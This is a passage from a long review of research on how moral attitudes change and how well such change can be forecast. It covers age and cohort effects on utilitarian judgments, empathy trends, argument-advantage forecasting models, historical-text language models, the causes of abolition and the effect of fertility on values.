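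Declining memory is a better candidate for a true effect of ageing. *Age-related Differences in Moral Decision-making* (Cho and Gutchess, 2025) compared 65 people aged 18–22 with 63 people aged 60 or over. People may refuse to sacrifice someone because they are unwilling to cause harm or because they give little weight to the number of lives saved. Most studies count both as deontological answers, but this one used process dissociation, which scores each person separately on concern for outcomes and unwillingness to cause harm. The older group scored lower on concern for outcomes but no higher on unwillingness to cause harm, and differences in working memory partly accounted for the gap in concern for outcomes. On this account, older people find it harder to weigh harms and benefits but are no stricter about killing than the young. McNair and colleagues found no age difference in numeracy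 or in enjoyment of thinking, but neither measures memory directly, and many of their older participants were university graduates.

If ageing itself made people less utilitarian, older people should give less utilitarian answers than younger people in most countries. *The Consequentialist Scale* reviews the literature and reports that most studies find this pattern, in more than one culture, although a few found the opposite. These exceptions count against any simple explanation. In *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments*, older Russians gave less utilitarian answers than younger ones (the correlation with age was −0.23), but the Western sample showed no significant correlation. Among the Russians, the clearest difference was between teenagers and everyone over 24, and age groups above 24 did not differ significantly from one another.

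Teenagers may account for some apparent generational change. *Adolescents Are More Utilitarian Than Adults in Group Moral Decision‐Making* found that adolescents were more willing than adults to sacrifice one life to save more, whether they decided alone or in groups. *A Mind-Reader Does Not Always Have Deontological Moral Judgments and Prosocial Behavior* tested 204 people in four age groups and found that the share who thought it wrong to harm an innocent person rose with age to a peak among younger adults, then fell. People would therefore seem to become less utilitarian with age in a comparison of 16-year-olds with 25-year-olds, but more utilitarian in a comparison of 25-year-olds with the oldest group.

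These studies give good reason to leave teenagers out of projections of attitudes toward sacrifice. They are weaker evidence that adults' attitudes change, because they all compared different people at one time, whereas the eight-year panel followed the same people and found no overall change.

### Older adults before and during the pandemic

A sudden event can also change how people of a given age answer moral questions. *Reduced utilitarian willingness to violate personal rights during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Antoniou, Romero-Kornblum and colleagues, 2021) compared 125 older adults who answered 24 dilemmas in 2014 with 133 others who answered them in 2020. Both groups came from the same long-running study of healthy ageing in San Francisco, and their average age was about 76.

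Eight of the dilemmas set the best outcome against someone's personal rights, such as whether to give one person a deadly injection to identify a cure for millions. On these, the 2020 group gave 0.72 fewer utilitarian answers on average, a drop of 9 percentage points. The other sixteen, which are closer to impartial beneficence, set the best outcome against the decider's own interests or against family and friends. On those, the 2020 group gave about 0.33 more utilitarian answers, so the total over all 24 dilemmas hardly changed (−0.39, not statistically significant). A survey limited to dilemmas about killing would have shown a decline in utilitarian thinking, even though the other dilemmas showed none.

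The drop doesn't contradict the generational shift, because participants in both years were born well before the 1960s, when the shift seems to start. Those in 2014 were born around 1937 and those in 2020 around 1944. Antoniou and colleagues suggest that the threat of death during the pandemic made people less willing to violate others' rights. But the 2014 and 2020 surveys also differed in payment (a $20 gift card in 2014, nothing in 2020), the questionnaire's appearance, and the share of white participants (97% in 2014, 86% in 2020).

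The evidence from younger people differs. In *Moral Decision-Making During COVID-19*, Francis and McNabb asked the same people about 14 sacrificial dilemmas before and during the pandemic. Antoniou and colleagues describe a first version of that study, which found no significant change between August 2019 and April 2020 among 83 participants with an average age of 35. They suggest that people may have tried to be consistent with their earlier answers, and that younger people were in much less danger. A sample of 83 could also have missed a modest change. At most, then, a major crisis may have moved one group's answers by 9 points in six years, which is more than the invented replacement process produces in twenty.

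### Empathy among American students

A long series of data on concern for others comes from the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, a questionnaire created in 1979 on which people rate their own empathy. It covers empathic concern (feeling for others) and perspective taking (imagining how things look to them).

Sara Konrath and two colleagues combined 72 studies of American college students from 1979 to 2009, with almost 14,000 participants. Medical Xpress (2010) quotes her as saying that students were about 40% lower in empathy than those of twenty or thirty years before, and that the biggest drop came after 2000. The 40% figure is hard to interpret because a self-rating scale has no natural zero. If the average answer falls from 3 to 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, it has dropped by 17%. If the five options are numbered from 0 to 4 instead, the same answers give a drop of 25%.

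A forecaster who extended the trend from 2009 would have predicted the wrong direction. In *Empathy trends in American youth between 1979 and 2018*, Konrath, Breithaupt and colleagues (2024) updated the series and found that the trend had reversed. They also used two large surveys of young people, the American Freshman survey and Monitoring the Future. Their conference summary, *The Kids Are Alright* (2022), puts the low point at 2008, after which empathy began to rise. According to NonProfit PRO, both empathic concern and perspective taking rose between 2008 and 2018, and economic conditions did not play a major role in the changes. The rise began with the Great Recession, so it would be easy to overstate the recession's role.

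The recovery of perspective taking is less certain. Vitaglione and Van Allen (2024), in *Is Trait Empathy Still Declining in American College Students?*, found that a cognitive measure of empathy had continued to fall, while an emotional one had recovered. But they had only 178 participants, so their study is weak evidence against three much larger data sets.

The timing also raises doubts about whether falling empathy made young people more willing to sacrifice someone. That explanation seemed plausible because Kahane and colleagues found that people with more empathic concern tend to be less accepting of instrumental harm. But willingness to sacrifice is supposed to have risen faster among people born after 1990, who reached college age from 2008 onward, just as students' empathy was recovering. Declining religious belief fits the timing better, although nobody has shown that it is the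 cause.

Self-reported empathy is also a doubtful guide to how selfishly people behave. Scientific American reports that people who describe themselves as empathic are more likely to help others, for example by taking notes for a sick classmate. This shows that the questionnaire can distinguish between students in the same year, but a student who scored 3 in 1980 might not have behaved like one who scored 3 in 2010, since people's idea of what counts as caring may have changed. Cooperation in laboratory games rose over much of the period in which students' empathy scores fell.

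The two measures also diverge in China. *Empathy Changes Among Chinese College Students in the Context of Marketization* found that students' empathy fell between 2009 and 2019. Over two decades that partly overlap with this period, researchers recorded increasing cooperation in games among Chinese participants of about the same age. A forecaster could therefore predict a more selfish China from the empathy scores or a more cooperative one from the games. The games are better evidence of what people will do with resources, because they measure what people do with money.

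### Why people see moral decline anyway

Popular impressions are an even worse guide to moral trends. Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023), in *The illusion of moral decline*, used surveys with more than 12 million responses and found that people in at least 60 countries believe morality is declining, and have believed so for at least 70 years. They attribute this both to individuals becoming less moral as they age and to each generation being less moral than the last.

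Mastroianni and Gilbert then looked at what people said about the morality of their contemporaries. If morality had been falling for decades, these reports should have become steadily more negative. In the Harvard Gazette (2023), Mastroianni says none of the survey items showed a meaningful change. PsyPost describes a further test in which participants could earn a bonus by correctly estimating how cooperation in laboratory games had changed since 1956. They guessed it had fallen by about 10 points, but it had risen by roughly that much.

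The explanation combines two biases. Bad behaviour attracts more attention than good behaviour, so people think the present is worse than it is. Bad feelings about past events also tend to fade, so the past seems better than it did at the time. Someone with both biases will see a decline in every decade, whatever actually happens. The theory would also explain why Americans said in 2020 that people in general had become less kind, honest and nice since 2005, but that the people they knew personally had improved. They learn about strangers largely from the news, but know their friends at first hand.

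Clearer Thinking's *Replication of a study from "The illusion of moral decline"* gave one of the original studies full marks for replicability, which supports the finding that people perceive a decline. The claim that no decline occurred is harder to establish, because people could keep giving those around them the same rating if standards of kindness fell along with behaviour. The cooperation experiments avoid this problem and don't show a decline either, but they cover a narrow kind of behaviour among students. The safest conclusion is that everyday decency has not collapsed, and that forecasts should give almost no weight to a widespread feeling that it has.

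### Which attitudes moved

The General Social Survey covers a much wider range of subjects. Michael Hout's *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends* (2021) examined 283 of its variables between 1972 and 2018. Later cohorts gave more liberal answers than earlier ones on most of these variables, and answers within the same cohort also became more liberal on many of them.

Here is how a researcher can divide a change into those two parts, with invented numbers:

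| | Share of adults, first survey | Support, first survey | Share of adults, last survey | Support, last survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older generation | 60% | 30% | 40% | 35% |
| Younger generation | 40% | 50% | 60% | 55% |
| All adults | 100% | 38% | 100% | 47% |

If attitudes within both generations had stayed the same, the new mix of generations would have raised support to 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 50% = 42%. Replacement therefore accounts for 4 of the 9 points, and change within generations for the other 5. The method avoids the identification problem because it counts ageing and the effects of the times together, as change within generations. The 4 points are the more dependable part for a forecast, because generations will go on replacing each other whatever happens in politics, while the change within generations could stop or reverse.

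Approval of same-sex relationships rose faster than any other major moral attitude in the survey, both because people changed their minds and because younger generations replaced older ones. Disapproval of extramarital sex barely moved. Since the early 1970s, between roughly 70% and 80% of Americans have called it always wrong. Support for legal abortion when a pregnancy seriously endangers a woman's health has also stayed close to 90%. Someone who assumed that people were becoming more permissive in general would have predicted the change in attitudes to same-sex relationships, but would have been wrong about extramarital sex. One possible explanation, though such explanations are easy to find afterwards, is that accepting affairs conflicts with the idea that partners owe each other loyalty, while accepting same-sex couples need not.

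Attitudes toward sacrificing people shifted between generations but did not change overall within the panel. Students' empathy changed a great deal, then partly or fully returned to its earlier level. There is no comparable data series on impartial beneficence.

American trends also don't represent trends worldwide. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) analysed World Values Survey responses from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. National values diverged, most sharply on tolerance and self-expression, and especially between rich Western countries and the rest, while neighbouring countries became more alike. This is evidence against the expectation that everyone would gradually adopt the values of Western democracies, at least over four decades in which much of the world became richer.

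When attitudes differ between countries, the world average also depends on where people are born. Suppose 30% of the world's adults live in region A and 70% in region B, and that 70% of adults in A and 30% in B hold some view. Worldwide support is 42%. A generation later, support has risen by 2 points in both regions, but lower birth rates have reduced region A's share of adults to 20%. Worldwide support has therefore fallen to 0.2 × 72% + 0.8 × 32% = 40%. Weighting by wealth instead of population could reverse the result again if region A is richer, since it may keep most of the resources while its share of births falls.

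## Forecasts of moral change checked against what happened

Changes in moral attitudes are easy to explain after they happen, but few researchers have published a forecast beforehand and later compared it with the result. A good test of a forecast is whether it comes closer to the result than a "no change" baseline, which predicts that the latest survey result will stay the same.

This baseline is harder to beat than it sounds. Suppose the share of people who hold some opinion rises from 40% to 44%. The baseline forecast of 40% misses by 4 points. A forecast of 46% misses by 2, but a forecast of 38% misses by 6. Researchers often square the errors before averaging them over many opinions, which turns these three into 16, 4 and 36, so one large miss can outweigh several small successes.

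### Inglehart and post-materialism

In 1971, Ronald Inglehart suggested that Western Europeans were moving from "materialist" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "post-materialist" values, which stress autonomy and self-expression. His evidence came from 1970 surveys in six countries that asked people to choose between goals such as fighting rising prices and protecting freedom of speech. Materialists outnumbered post-materialists by more than 12 to 1 among people aged 65 and over, but post-materialists were slightly more numerous among those under 25.

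Inglehart treated these differences as a cohort effect. He hypothesized that people give priority to whatever is scarce and that they largely keep the values they formed while growing up. He therefore forecast that young people raised in post-war prosperity would stay post-materialist and gradually replace their elders.

Inglehart (2008), in *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006*, compared the prediction with 35 years of surveys:

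| | Early 1970s | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Six Western European countries | 4 materialists for each post-materialist | Slightly more post-materialists |
| United States | 3 materialists for each post-materialist | 2 post-materialists for each materialist |

Generations did not become more materialist as they aged, and most were slightly more post-materialist at the end of the period than at the start. The prediction was therefore correct about the direction of change over a long period, and a forecast of no change would have been badly wrong.

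The size of the change is a weaker test. Inglehart writes that the age differences in 1970 implied roughly equal numbers of materialists and post-materialists within four decades. That is close to what happened, but he wrote this in 2008, when he already knew the result. He also acknowledges that answers vary with current inflation. Prices were rising more slowly in Western Europe in 2006 than in 1970, so some of the shift may be temporary.

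Europeans born between 1966 and 1985 were, if anything, slightly less post-materialist than those born in the two decades before, so a forecast that each new generation would be more post-materialist than the last would have been wrong. Inglehart attributes this to stagnant incomes, welfare cuts and high youth unemployment. He expected generational replacement to make Europeans slightly more post-materialist for about two decades and then stop doing so, unless people became more secure again. Predicting this in 1970 would also have required an economic forecast. If critics are right that education and religion shape these values more than early security does, it would instead have required predicting how education and religion would change.

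### Arguments that persuade both sides

Moral argument theory, which Kimmo Eriksson and Pontus Strimling proposed in 2015, is a way to forecast opinions without comparing generations. According to the theory, arguments about harm, fairness and liberty can persuade almost anyone, while arguments about authority, loyalty and purity mainly persuade conservatives. An opinion that is easier to defend than its opposite with the first kind of argument should therefore slowly gain support.

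Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, describe the process with a mathematical model. As a simple example with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 liberals and 1,000 conservatives are each evenly split on an issue. Everyone hears one argument from a random person, so about half hear an argument for the opinion they don't hold. Such an argument changes a person's mind 10% of the time, except that liberals who already hold the better-supported opinion switch only 8% of the time. As a result, 25 liberals adopt that opinion and 20 abandon it, while 25 conservatives move each way. In the next round, conservatives hear slightly more arguments for the opinion because slightly more people hold it, and they begin to move toward it too.

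Persuasion experiments give this some support. For *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) gave 375 people arguments on nine issues. According to the Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*, arguments about care and fairness could persuade both liberals and conservatives, while more conservative arguments mostly persuaded people who were already conservative. But Strimling and colleagues note that earlier experiments had mixed results.

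To turn the theory into forecasts, researchers measure each opinion's "argument advantage". They show people a list of general arguments and ask which ones support the opinion and which support its opposite. Here is the calculation for three arguments, with invented percentages:

| Argument | Share choosing it for the opinion | Share choosing it for the opposite | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone acts unfairly | 50% | 30% | 0.20 |
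| Someone is denied their rights | 60% | 20% | 0.40 |
| Someone suffers physical harm | 30% | 30% | 0 |

The argument advantage is the average difference, which here is 0.20. It excludes arguments about authority, loyalty and purity. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a negative value means the opposite opinion is expected to gain support.

Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, convert the score into a speed of change:

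logit(share after t years) = logit(share now) + (α + β × argument advantage) × t

Here logit(y) = ln(y ÷ (1 − y)), which keeps the predicted share between 0 and 100%. The researchers estimated α at about 0 and β at about 0.24 from trends in the General Social Survey up to 2018. With an argument advantage of 0.20, an opinion gains 0.24 × 0.20 = 0.048 a year on the logit scale. Over ten years, an opinion that starts at 40% rises to about 52%, while one that starts at 4% rises to only 6.3% because a rare opinion has few people to argue for it.

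### How the argument forecasts scored

The researchers first tried the method on the past. They pretended to be in an earlier year and forecast American support for 63 opinions in 2018. These are the average squared errors:

| Starting year | No change | Extending past trends | Argument advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 44.9 | 27.8 | 19.9 |
| 2012 | 44.7 | 27.8 | 25.1 |
| 2014 | 22.9 | 18.3 | 15.5 |
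| 2016 | 8.6 | 6.5 | 6.4 |

Over eight years, forecasts that assumed no change were typically off by about 6.7 points, while forecasts based on argument advantage were off by about 4.5 (the square roots of 44.9 and 19.9). Using argument advantage helped less over two years, when opinions had moved less and sampling error mattered more.

A forecaster in 2010 could not have done this, however, because researchers measured these argument advantages later. People may find it easier to think of fairness arguments for a side that has been winning. But *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions* found that ratings depended very little on the raters' own opinions, ideology or nationality, so simple bias toward one's own side is unlikely. Knowing which side won could still have influenced all the raters. Nobody has directly tested whether argument advantages stay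 the same over time.

The next General Social Survey was the fairest test because Strimling and colleagues registered their predictions before its release. The pandemic delayed the survey from 2020 to 2021, so they extended the predictions by a year. On the 60 opinions it included, the average squared error was 29.7 for both argument advantage and extending past trends, and 32.7 for assuming no change. The typical error for argument advantage was therefore 5.4 points, only slightly better than the 5.7 points for assuming no change. Argument advantage got the direction right for 68% of the opinions, compared with 60% for past trends.

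Changes in method and outside events made this survey hard to forecast. Interviewers had previously visited people at home, but this time most respondents answered online, and the response rate fell from 60% to 17%. Some of the apparent change in opinion may therefore be a change in who answered. During the fieldwork, a mob attacked the United States Capitol, and the forecasts did worse than the baseline on whether people who advocate military rule should be free to speak.

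When the researchers left out 14 items connected to the attack or to the protests after the police killing of George Floyd, predictions based on argument advantage had an error of 15.7, compared with 21.3 for predicting no change and 18.3 for predictions based on past trends. This is encouraging, but they hadn't planned this analysis, and a forecaster can't know which opinions a future crisis will affect. Their published predictions run to 2030, so later surveys can provide better tests.

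### What the theory can say about utilitarianism

Across 33 issues in 94 societies, the global study found a correlation of 0.63 between argument advantage and how opinions had changed, so argument advantage accounted for about 40% of the differences between issues. The relationship was stronger in societies that rely more on arguments about harm and fairness. Americans and Greeks rated the arguments almost identically, which supports using one set of ratings for many countries. But the opinions had already changed when the researchers collected the ratings, so the study tests an explanation more than a forecast. For 25 issues with enough data, the correlation between earlier and later change was 0.66, so extending past trends might have worked about as well as using argument advantage.

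The theory did best on sexual morality. Homosexuality had the largest argument advantage, and the odds of a person finding it justifiable nearly doubled every ten years. It did worse on several questions about what people owe to others:

| Opinion | Argument advantage | Observed change per decade, in logits |
|---|---|---|
| Immigrants should have the same rights | +0.47 | −0.24 |
| People should help friends who are less well off | +0.08 | −0.07 |
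| People should take care of themselves before helping others | −0.15 | +0.08 |
| Parents should do their best for their children even at their own expense | −0.08 | +0.16 |

All four opinions moved in the opposite direction to the theory's prediction. The changes are modest. A change of −0.24 takes an opinion from 50% to 44%, and one of +0.08 takes it from 50% to 52%. Exceptions are also easy to find once the results are known, and three of the four argument advantages are small. Still, these questions are closer to self-regarding preferences than questions about sex before marriage are, so the theory's overall record probably overstates how well it would forecast selfishness.

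Utilitarianism as a whole is harder to forecast, because the method works on single opinions and a utilitarian has to accept several. Neither the American nor the global study measured the argument advantage of impartial beneficence or instrumental harm. The theory would probably predict growing support for impartial beneficence, since people can defend it by appealing to fairness, while its opponents often appeal to loyalty. For instrumental harm, it could predict either growing or falling support. Sacrificing one person prevents more deaths, but the arguments that count in the theory include "we should not kill" and "we should not deny someone his or her rights", which both support refusing. If raters judged that the arguments favoured refusing, the theory would predict falling support for instrumental harm, whereas Hannikainen and colleagues found more support in later generations.

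### Experts and people's predictions about themselves

Researchers can also ask social scientists for forecasts. The Forecasting Collaborative, a large group of social scientists, did this in two tournaments and reported the results in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023). Teams received past data and predicted up to a year of monthly values for ideological preferences, political polarization, life satisfaction, sentiment on social media, and gender and racial bias. The first tournament had 86 teams, and the second, which began six months later and let teams update their forecasts, had 120.

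On average, the social scientists did no better than simple statistical models, such as the historical average or a straight line through past data. They also did no better than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. Teams were more accurate when they had expertise in the subject, used simpler models and relied on past data.

A year is a very short time for moral change, and much of what the teams had to predict was probably noise. The tournaments also began in 2020, early in the pandemic. Their results therefore don't show that experts would fail at fifty-year forecasts of values, but they give little reason to prefer an expert's judgment to a simple trend.

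People seem to underestimate how much their own values will change. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much they had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. At every age, people reported more change than others of a similar age predicted. The researchers argued that if 40-year-olds say they changed a lot in their thirties, 30-year-olds who expect little change are probably mistaken.

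But the 40-year-olds might be the mistaken ones, since people can misremember what they used to value. The researchers compared their personality results with a panel that measured the same people about ten years apart, but this doesn't settle the question for values. The small drift in Lersch's long panels gives some support to the people who expected little change.

Comparing predicted change with actual change also raises a statistical problem. Suppose a woman rates the importance of tradition as 4 out of 7, and in ten years is equally likely to rate it 2, 4 or 6. Her best guess is 4, so she predicts no change. Yet on average her rating will move by (2 + 0 + 2) ÷ 3, or about 1.3 points. She has made no mistake, because she can expect to change without knowing in which direction. A fairer study would also ask people how uncertain they are.

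### Language models trained on old books

Historical texts cover much longer periods than surveys. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used them in *ProgressGym* to build a forecasting task for language models. They worry that AI systems trained on today's preferences could entrench today's moral mistakes, and want systems that can anticipate moral progress.

The researchers started with Llama 3, Meta's language model trained on modern text, and further trained copies of it on texts from each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, so that each copy could stand in for the people of its century. To compare the copies, they asked them thousands of questions about morality and worldviews and reduced the answers to 19 scores.

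In the forecasting task, PG-Predict, an AI system moves through the centuries in order and learns from the preferences of each century's model. It earns points when its 19 scores resemble those of later centuries, with more weight on the distant future. The simplest strategy is to match the latest century without predicting further change. Other strategies extend past changes in a straight line or along a curve.

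The researchers tried these strategies with two training methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first builds a separate model of what people prefer, while direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the preferences directly. These are the best scores for each combination, where higher is better:

| Strategy | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Match the latest century | 23.3 | 31.7 |
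| Extend a straight line one century ahead | 27.2 | 31.3 |
| Extend a curve two centuries ahead | 29.5 | 30.1 |

The highest score came from matching the latest century, which amounts to predicting no change. Extrapolation helped only with RLHF, and even there its best score was below every DPO score. The DPO scores differ only slightly, and Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory. They also acknowledge that their models reflect historical trends only to a limited extent and that the texts lack cultural diversity.

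The more basic problem is leakage, meaning that the forecaster already has information about the answer. Llama 3 was trained on modern text before it was trained on text selected from the thirteenth century. The "medieval" model may therefore reflect a good deal of modern morality, and models of different centuries may resemble each other because they all started from Llama 3. A system built on such a model can also do well by reproducing what it learned about later periods in training.

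Leakage affects other tests as well. Suppose someone in 2026 gives a language model opinion data from 1988 and asks it to predict American support for same-sex marriage in 2018. The model was almost certainly trained on text that reports the outcome, and telling it to ignore everything after 1988 doesn't remove what it learned. Researchers could train a new model only on text written before the cut-off, but little text survives from early centuries, so a model with a very early cut-off would be weak. They would also need to avoid choosing only questions that later turned out to matter. The cleanest solution is to record forecasts now and check them once the outcomes are known.

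Predicting survey answers is a different task from predicting moral change. Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions of Public Opinions*, trained models on answers to American surveys, which improved the models' predictions of how groups would answer new questions. But a model that can predict a missing answer in this year's survey may have learned only how today's opinions correlate, and those correlations could change by 2050.

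### Possibilities without probabilities

Some philosophers think precise forecasts of values are the wrong goal. Danaher, in *Axiological Futurism*, proposes mapping the value systems that future societies might adopt. A map starts with what a society counts as good, whose good matters, which goods and beings come first, and whether people should maximize what is good or, for example, protect it. Societies can change by adding or dropping a good, widening or narrowing the set of beings who matter, or reordering their priorities.

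New ideas and new material conditions can both cause such changes, and Danaher thinks they usually work together. The abolition of slavery, for instance, followed both moral argument and the arrival of machines that replaced some forced labour.

With three options for each of the four elements, there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible value systems, including classical utilitarianism. This count doesn't give the probability that any one of them will prevail, because splitting one option into two would change the number of systems without making any future more or less likely. Forecasters can use the list only to notice possibilities they left out, such as a future society that cares about all sentient beings but doesn't try to maximize anything.

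Danaher accepts that some possibilities are too far-fetched to matter, such as a society in which the only good is the pleasure of scratching one's knees. Hopster (2022), in *Future value change*, suggests a way to exclude them. A realistic possibility must fit what people already know about the world, and there must be some positive reason to take it seriously, such as a historical precedent or a well-understood mechanism that would bring the change about.

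Hopster also warns against using a fixed list of goods. Sustainability became a widely shared value only in the late twentieth century, and the stigma of being born outside marriage has largely disappeared in England. A philosopher listing possible values in 1900 might have left out sustainability and taken the stigma for granted.

A large rise in utilitarianism seems to pass Hopster's test. Moral argument and generational replacement could plausibly cause it, and the rise in American support for same-sex marriage is a precedent for rapid change. A sharp decline in concern for strangers passes too, since nationalist movements have narrowed moral concern before. The test therefore doesn't help estimate whether utilitarians will control 4% or 15% of future resources.

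Hopster thinks it may be impossible to assign probabilities to moral changes, and recommends starting with the changes that would do the most harm and then asking whether they are realistic. He compares this to planning for the collapse of an ocean current, which can deserve attention even if climate scientists consider it very unlikely. This may be more useful than a rough forecast to someone designing a technology that will last for decades. But there is no obvious way to score a set of scenarios against a baseline. A set broad enough to include every outcome could never be wrong, but it would give no reason to prepare for one outcome more than another.

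Hopster also asks whether a value's past stability shows that it will last, and suggests that this may depend on whether people have seriously challenged it. By that standard, after two centuries of debate, utilitarianism's minority status is somewhat better evidence that it will remain a minority view than if nobody had defended it. But Hopster considers the question unresolved, and most of the debate over utilitarianism took place among a small, educated part of the population.

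### Forecasts that change the result

A published forecast can also affect the values it describes. Danaher gives the example of a future society without privacy. Supporters may use the forecast to argue for laws that help make it come true, while opponents may organize against those laws and make it fail. He also notes that American judges have sometimes reasoned toward a conclusion because they wanted to be on the "right side of history". If a forecast influences such a ruling and the ruling then influences the public, the forecast may look accurate partly because the judges believed it.

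The effect need not make accurate forecasting impossible. Suppose 40% of people would support some practice if nobody published a forecast, and each 10 points of predicted support add 2 points of actual support:

actual support = 40 + 0.2 × predicted support

A forecast of 40% would lead to 48% support and so be wrong, while a forecast of 50% would be correct. If forecasts reduced support at the same rate, the correct forecast would be about 33%. A forecaster who knew the size and direction of the effect could correct for it, but nobody has measured either for moral attitudes.

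The forecasts with the best scores so far probably had little influence on the attitudes they predicted. For example, a prediction about spanking registered by three researchers in Sweden changed few Americans' views on it. A prominent forecast that nearly everyone will come to hold, or abandon, a moral view would have more influence, especially if its readers have the power to act on it.

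## Arguments about the values of future humans

Researchers have been able to check forecasts reaching at most a few decades ahead. To forecast values in the year 2500, philosophers and historians have to argue from what makes values spread, survive or die out. Several of their arguments imply that today's mix of utilitarian and self-regarding views won't last, though the arguments lead to different conclusions about what would replace it.

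### Whether history could have gone differently

Explicit utilitarianism is only a few centuries old in Europe, but a related view appeared in China in the fifth century BC. The Mohists, followers of the philosopher Mozi, held that people should care about everyone impartially. They judged customs by their benefit to the world, by which they meant wealth, population and social order rather than pleasure. The two societies had almost no contact, which suggests that the idea is not just a peculiarity of Bentham's England. But the Mohist school faded after China's unification in 221 BC, so a society can also lose the idea. Two cases are too few to estimate how often it would arise or survive if history ran again.

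The abolition of slavery offers much more evidence. Its opponents were also a small minority for a long time. Danaher notes that people may always have contested the moral inferiority of slaves to some extent, and Aristotle mentioned critics who thought slavery unjust. A forecaster in 1750 could have pointed to two thousand years in which such critics had no success. By 1888, every country in the Americas had abolished slavery.

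The philosopher William MacAskill makes the abolition of slavery his main example of moral change in chapter 3 of *What We Owe the Future* (2022). According to HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023), he uses the British abolitionist campaign of the late eighteenth century to illustrate what collective moral action can achieve and what leads people to widen their moral concern. He also claims that slavery might never have ended without the early abolitionists. If so, the values most people now hold about slavery depended on a few campaigners who could easily have failed.

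The main rival explanation of abolition is economic. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that industrialization was making slavery less profitable, so abolition ended an institution already in decline. Seymour Drescher's *Econocide* (1977) persuaded most specialists otherwise by showing that the British slave trade was thriving when Parliament banned it in 1807. Christopher Brown, a historian at Columbia University, has written that few historians have accepted the economic explanation since.

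Brown explains in *Making Sense of Moral Change* that the American Revolution and its aftermath helped bring together the group that began campaigning against the slave trade in the late 1780s. Britain and the American colonists had accused each other of hypocrisy about liberty, and after Britain's defeat campaigners could present abolition as a way to restore the nation's moral standing. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Brown for its podcast, reports that he rejects the common belief that slavery was sure to end once people became richer and better educated.

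Historians who think abolition was likely can appeal to ideas instead of economics. As wage labour and talk of individual rights spread, slavery became harder to defend. Vermont banned it in 1777, Pennsylvania began gradual abolition in 1780 and Denmark decided in 1792 to end its slave trade, all before Britain acted. But these campaigns influenced one another, so they aren't independent cases. The later spread of abolition is even weaker evidence. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), point out that many countries gave up slave trading and ownership under British pressure, so they should count as far fewer observations than the number of countries suggests.

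The two sides may also be answering different questions. Brown's research explains why the campaign began in the late 1780s and not earlier, but an event's timing can be accidental even if the event is likely in the long run. Suppose an abolition movement had a 10% chance of succeeding in each decade after 1780. Nobody could have predicted the decade, yet the chance of no success in 200 years would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. On these invented numbers, abolition was likely but not inevitable. The real probability is unknown because there is only one history to look at.

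Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* raises a different objection, that moral persuasion alone didn't end slavery. MacAskill singles out the Quaker campaigner Benjamin Lay but never mentions Toussaint Louverture, who led the revolution of enslaved people in Haiti, or Abraham Lincoln. Revolution, war and payments to slave owners also helped end slavery. Abolition still wasn't inevitable, since wars can go either way too, but a forecaster relying on a 1790 survey of attitudes to slavery would have missed much of what decided the outcome.

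MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that modern values might have been less individualistic if China had industrialized first, and more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War. If they are right, today's distribution of moral views is a poor guide to the distant future. This widens the range of possible futures for utilitarianism, but doesn't show whether utilitarians will become more or less common.

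### Values that raise fertility

Selection arguments predict the direction in which a population's values will change. If people with some value have more children than others, and the children tend to share that value, it becomes more common even if nobody changes their mind.

*Differential fertility makes society more conservative on family values* (Vogl and Freese, 2020) measures how differences in family size affect attitudes in the United States. It compares the actual population with one in which every family counts equally, whatever its size. In an invented example, 100 couples have one child each and 100 have four, and 30% of the only children and 50% of the others oppose abortion. Opposition is 40% when averaged over families and 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 50% = 46% when averaged over the 500 children, so the larger families' extra children raise it by 6 percentage points.

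The researchers applied this to 12,017 adults whom the General Social Survey interviewed between 2004 and 2018:

| | Opposed to abortion on request | Opposed to same-sex marriage |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share | 57% | 41% |
| Share if every family counted equally | 53% | 38% |
| Increase for each additional sibling | 2.6 points | 2.3 points |

People from large families are on average more religious and less educated, and these two characteristics account for most of the correlation between family size and conservatism. Vogl and Freese's calculation requires only this correlation, and they don't claim that having more siblings makes anyone conservative.

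An effect of 3 or 4 points is small next to other kinds of change, such as the fall in opposition to same-sex marriage from 58% to 25% over the same fourteen years. But the effect of family size did not shrink as opposition fell, so it accounted for a growing share of the opposition that remained. In 2018 there were 54.8 million opponents, and Vogl and Freese estimate that there would have been 7.9 million fewer if attitudes had been unrelated to family size. *Demography leads to more conservative European societies*, by Fieder and Huber, used similar questions with large European samples and found a similar link between conservative attitudes and number of children in most countries.

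Conservative views on taxes, immigration and guns had weaker links with family size, and some of the links were negative, so these findings don't show selection for conservatism in general, let alone for selfishness. Nobody has made the same calculation for utilitarian views. Kahane and colleagues found that more religious people scored higher on impartial beneficence, so if religious families keep growing faster, concern for strangers might rise a little.

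The history of family size shows that persuasion can easily change values faster than differences in fertility do. People who want few children leave fewer descendants to inherit that wish, yet small families have become normal in most rich countries. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that American fertility fell below four children per woman in the late nineteenth century, and that the country would now have more than a billion people if it hadn't. Selection takes generations and works only if children keep their parents' values, while a fashion can spread across a country within a decade.

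### Competition and patience

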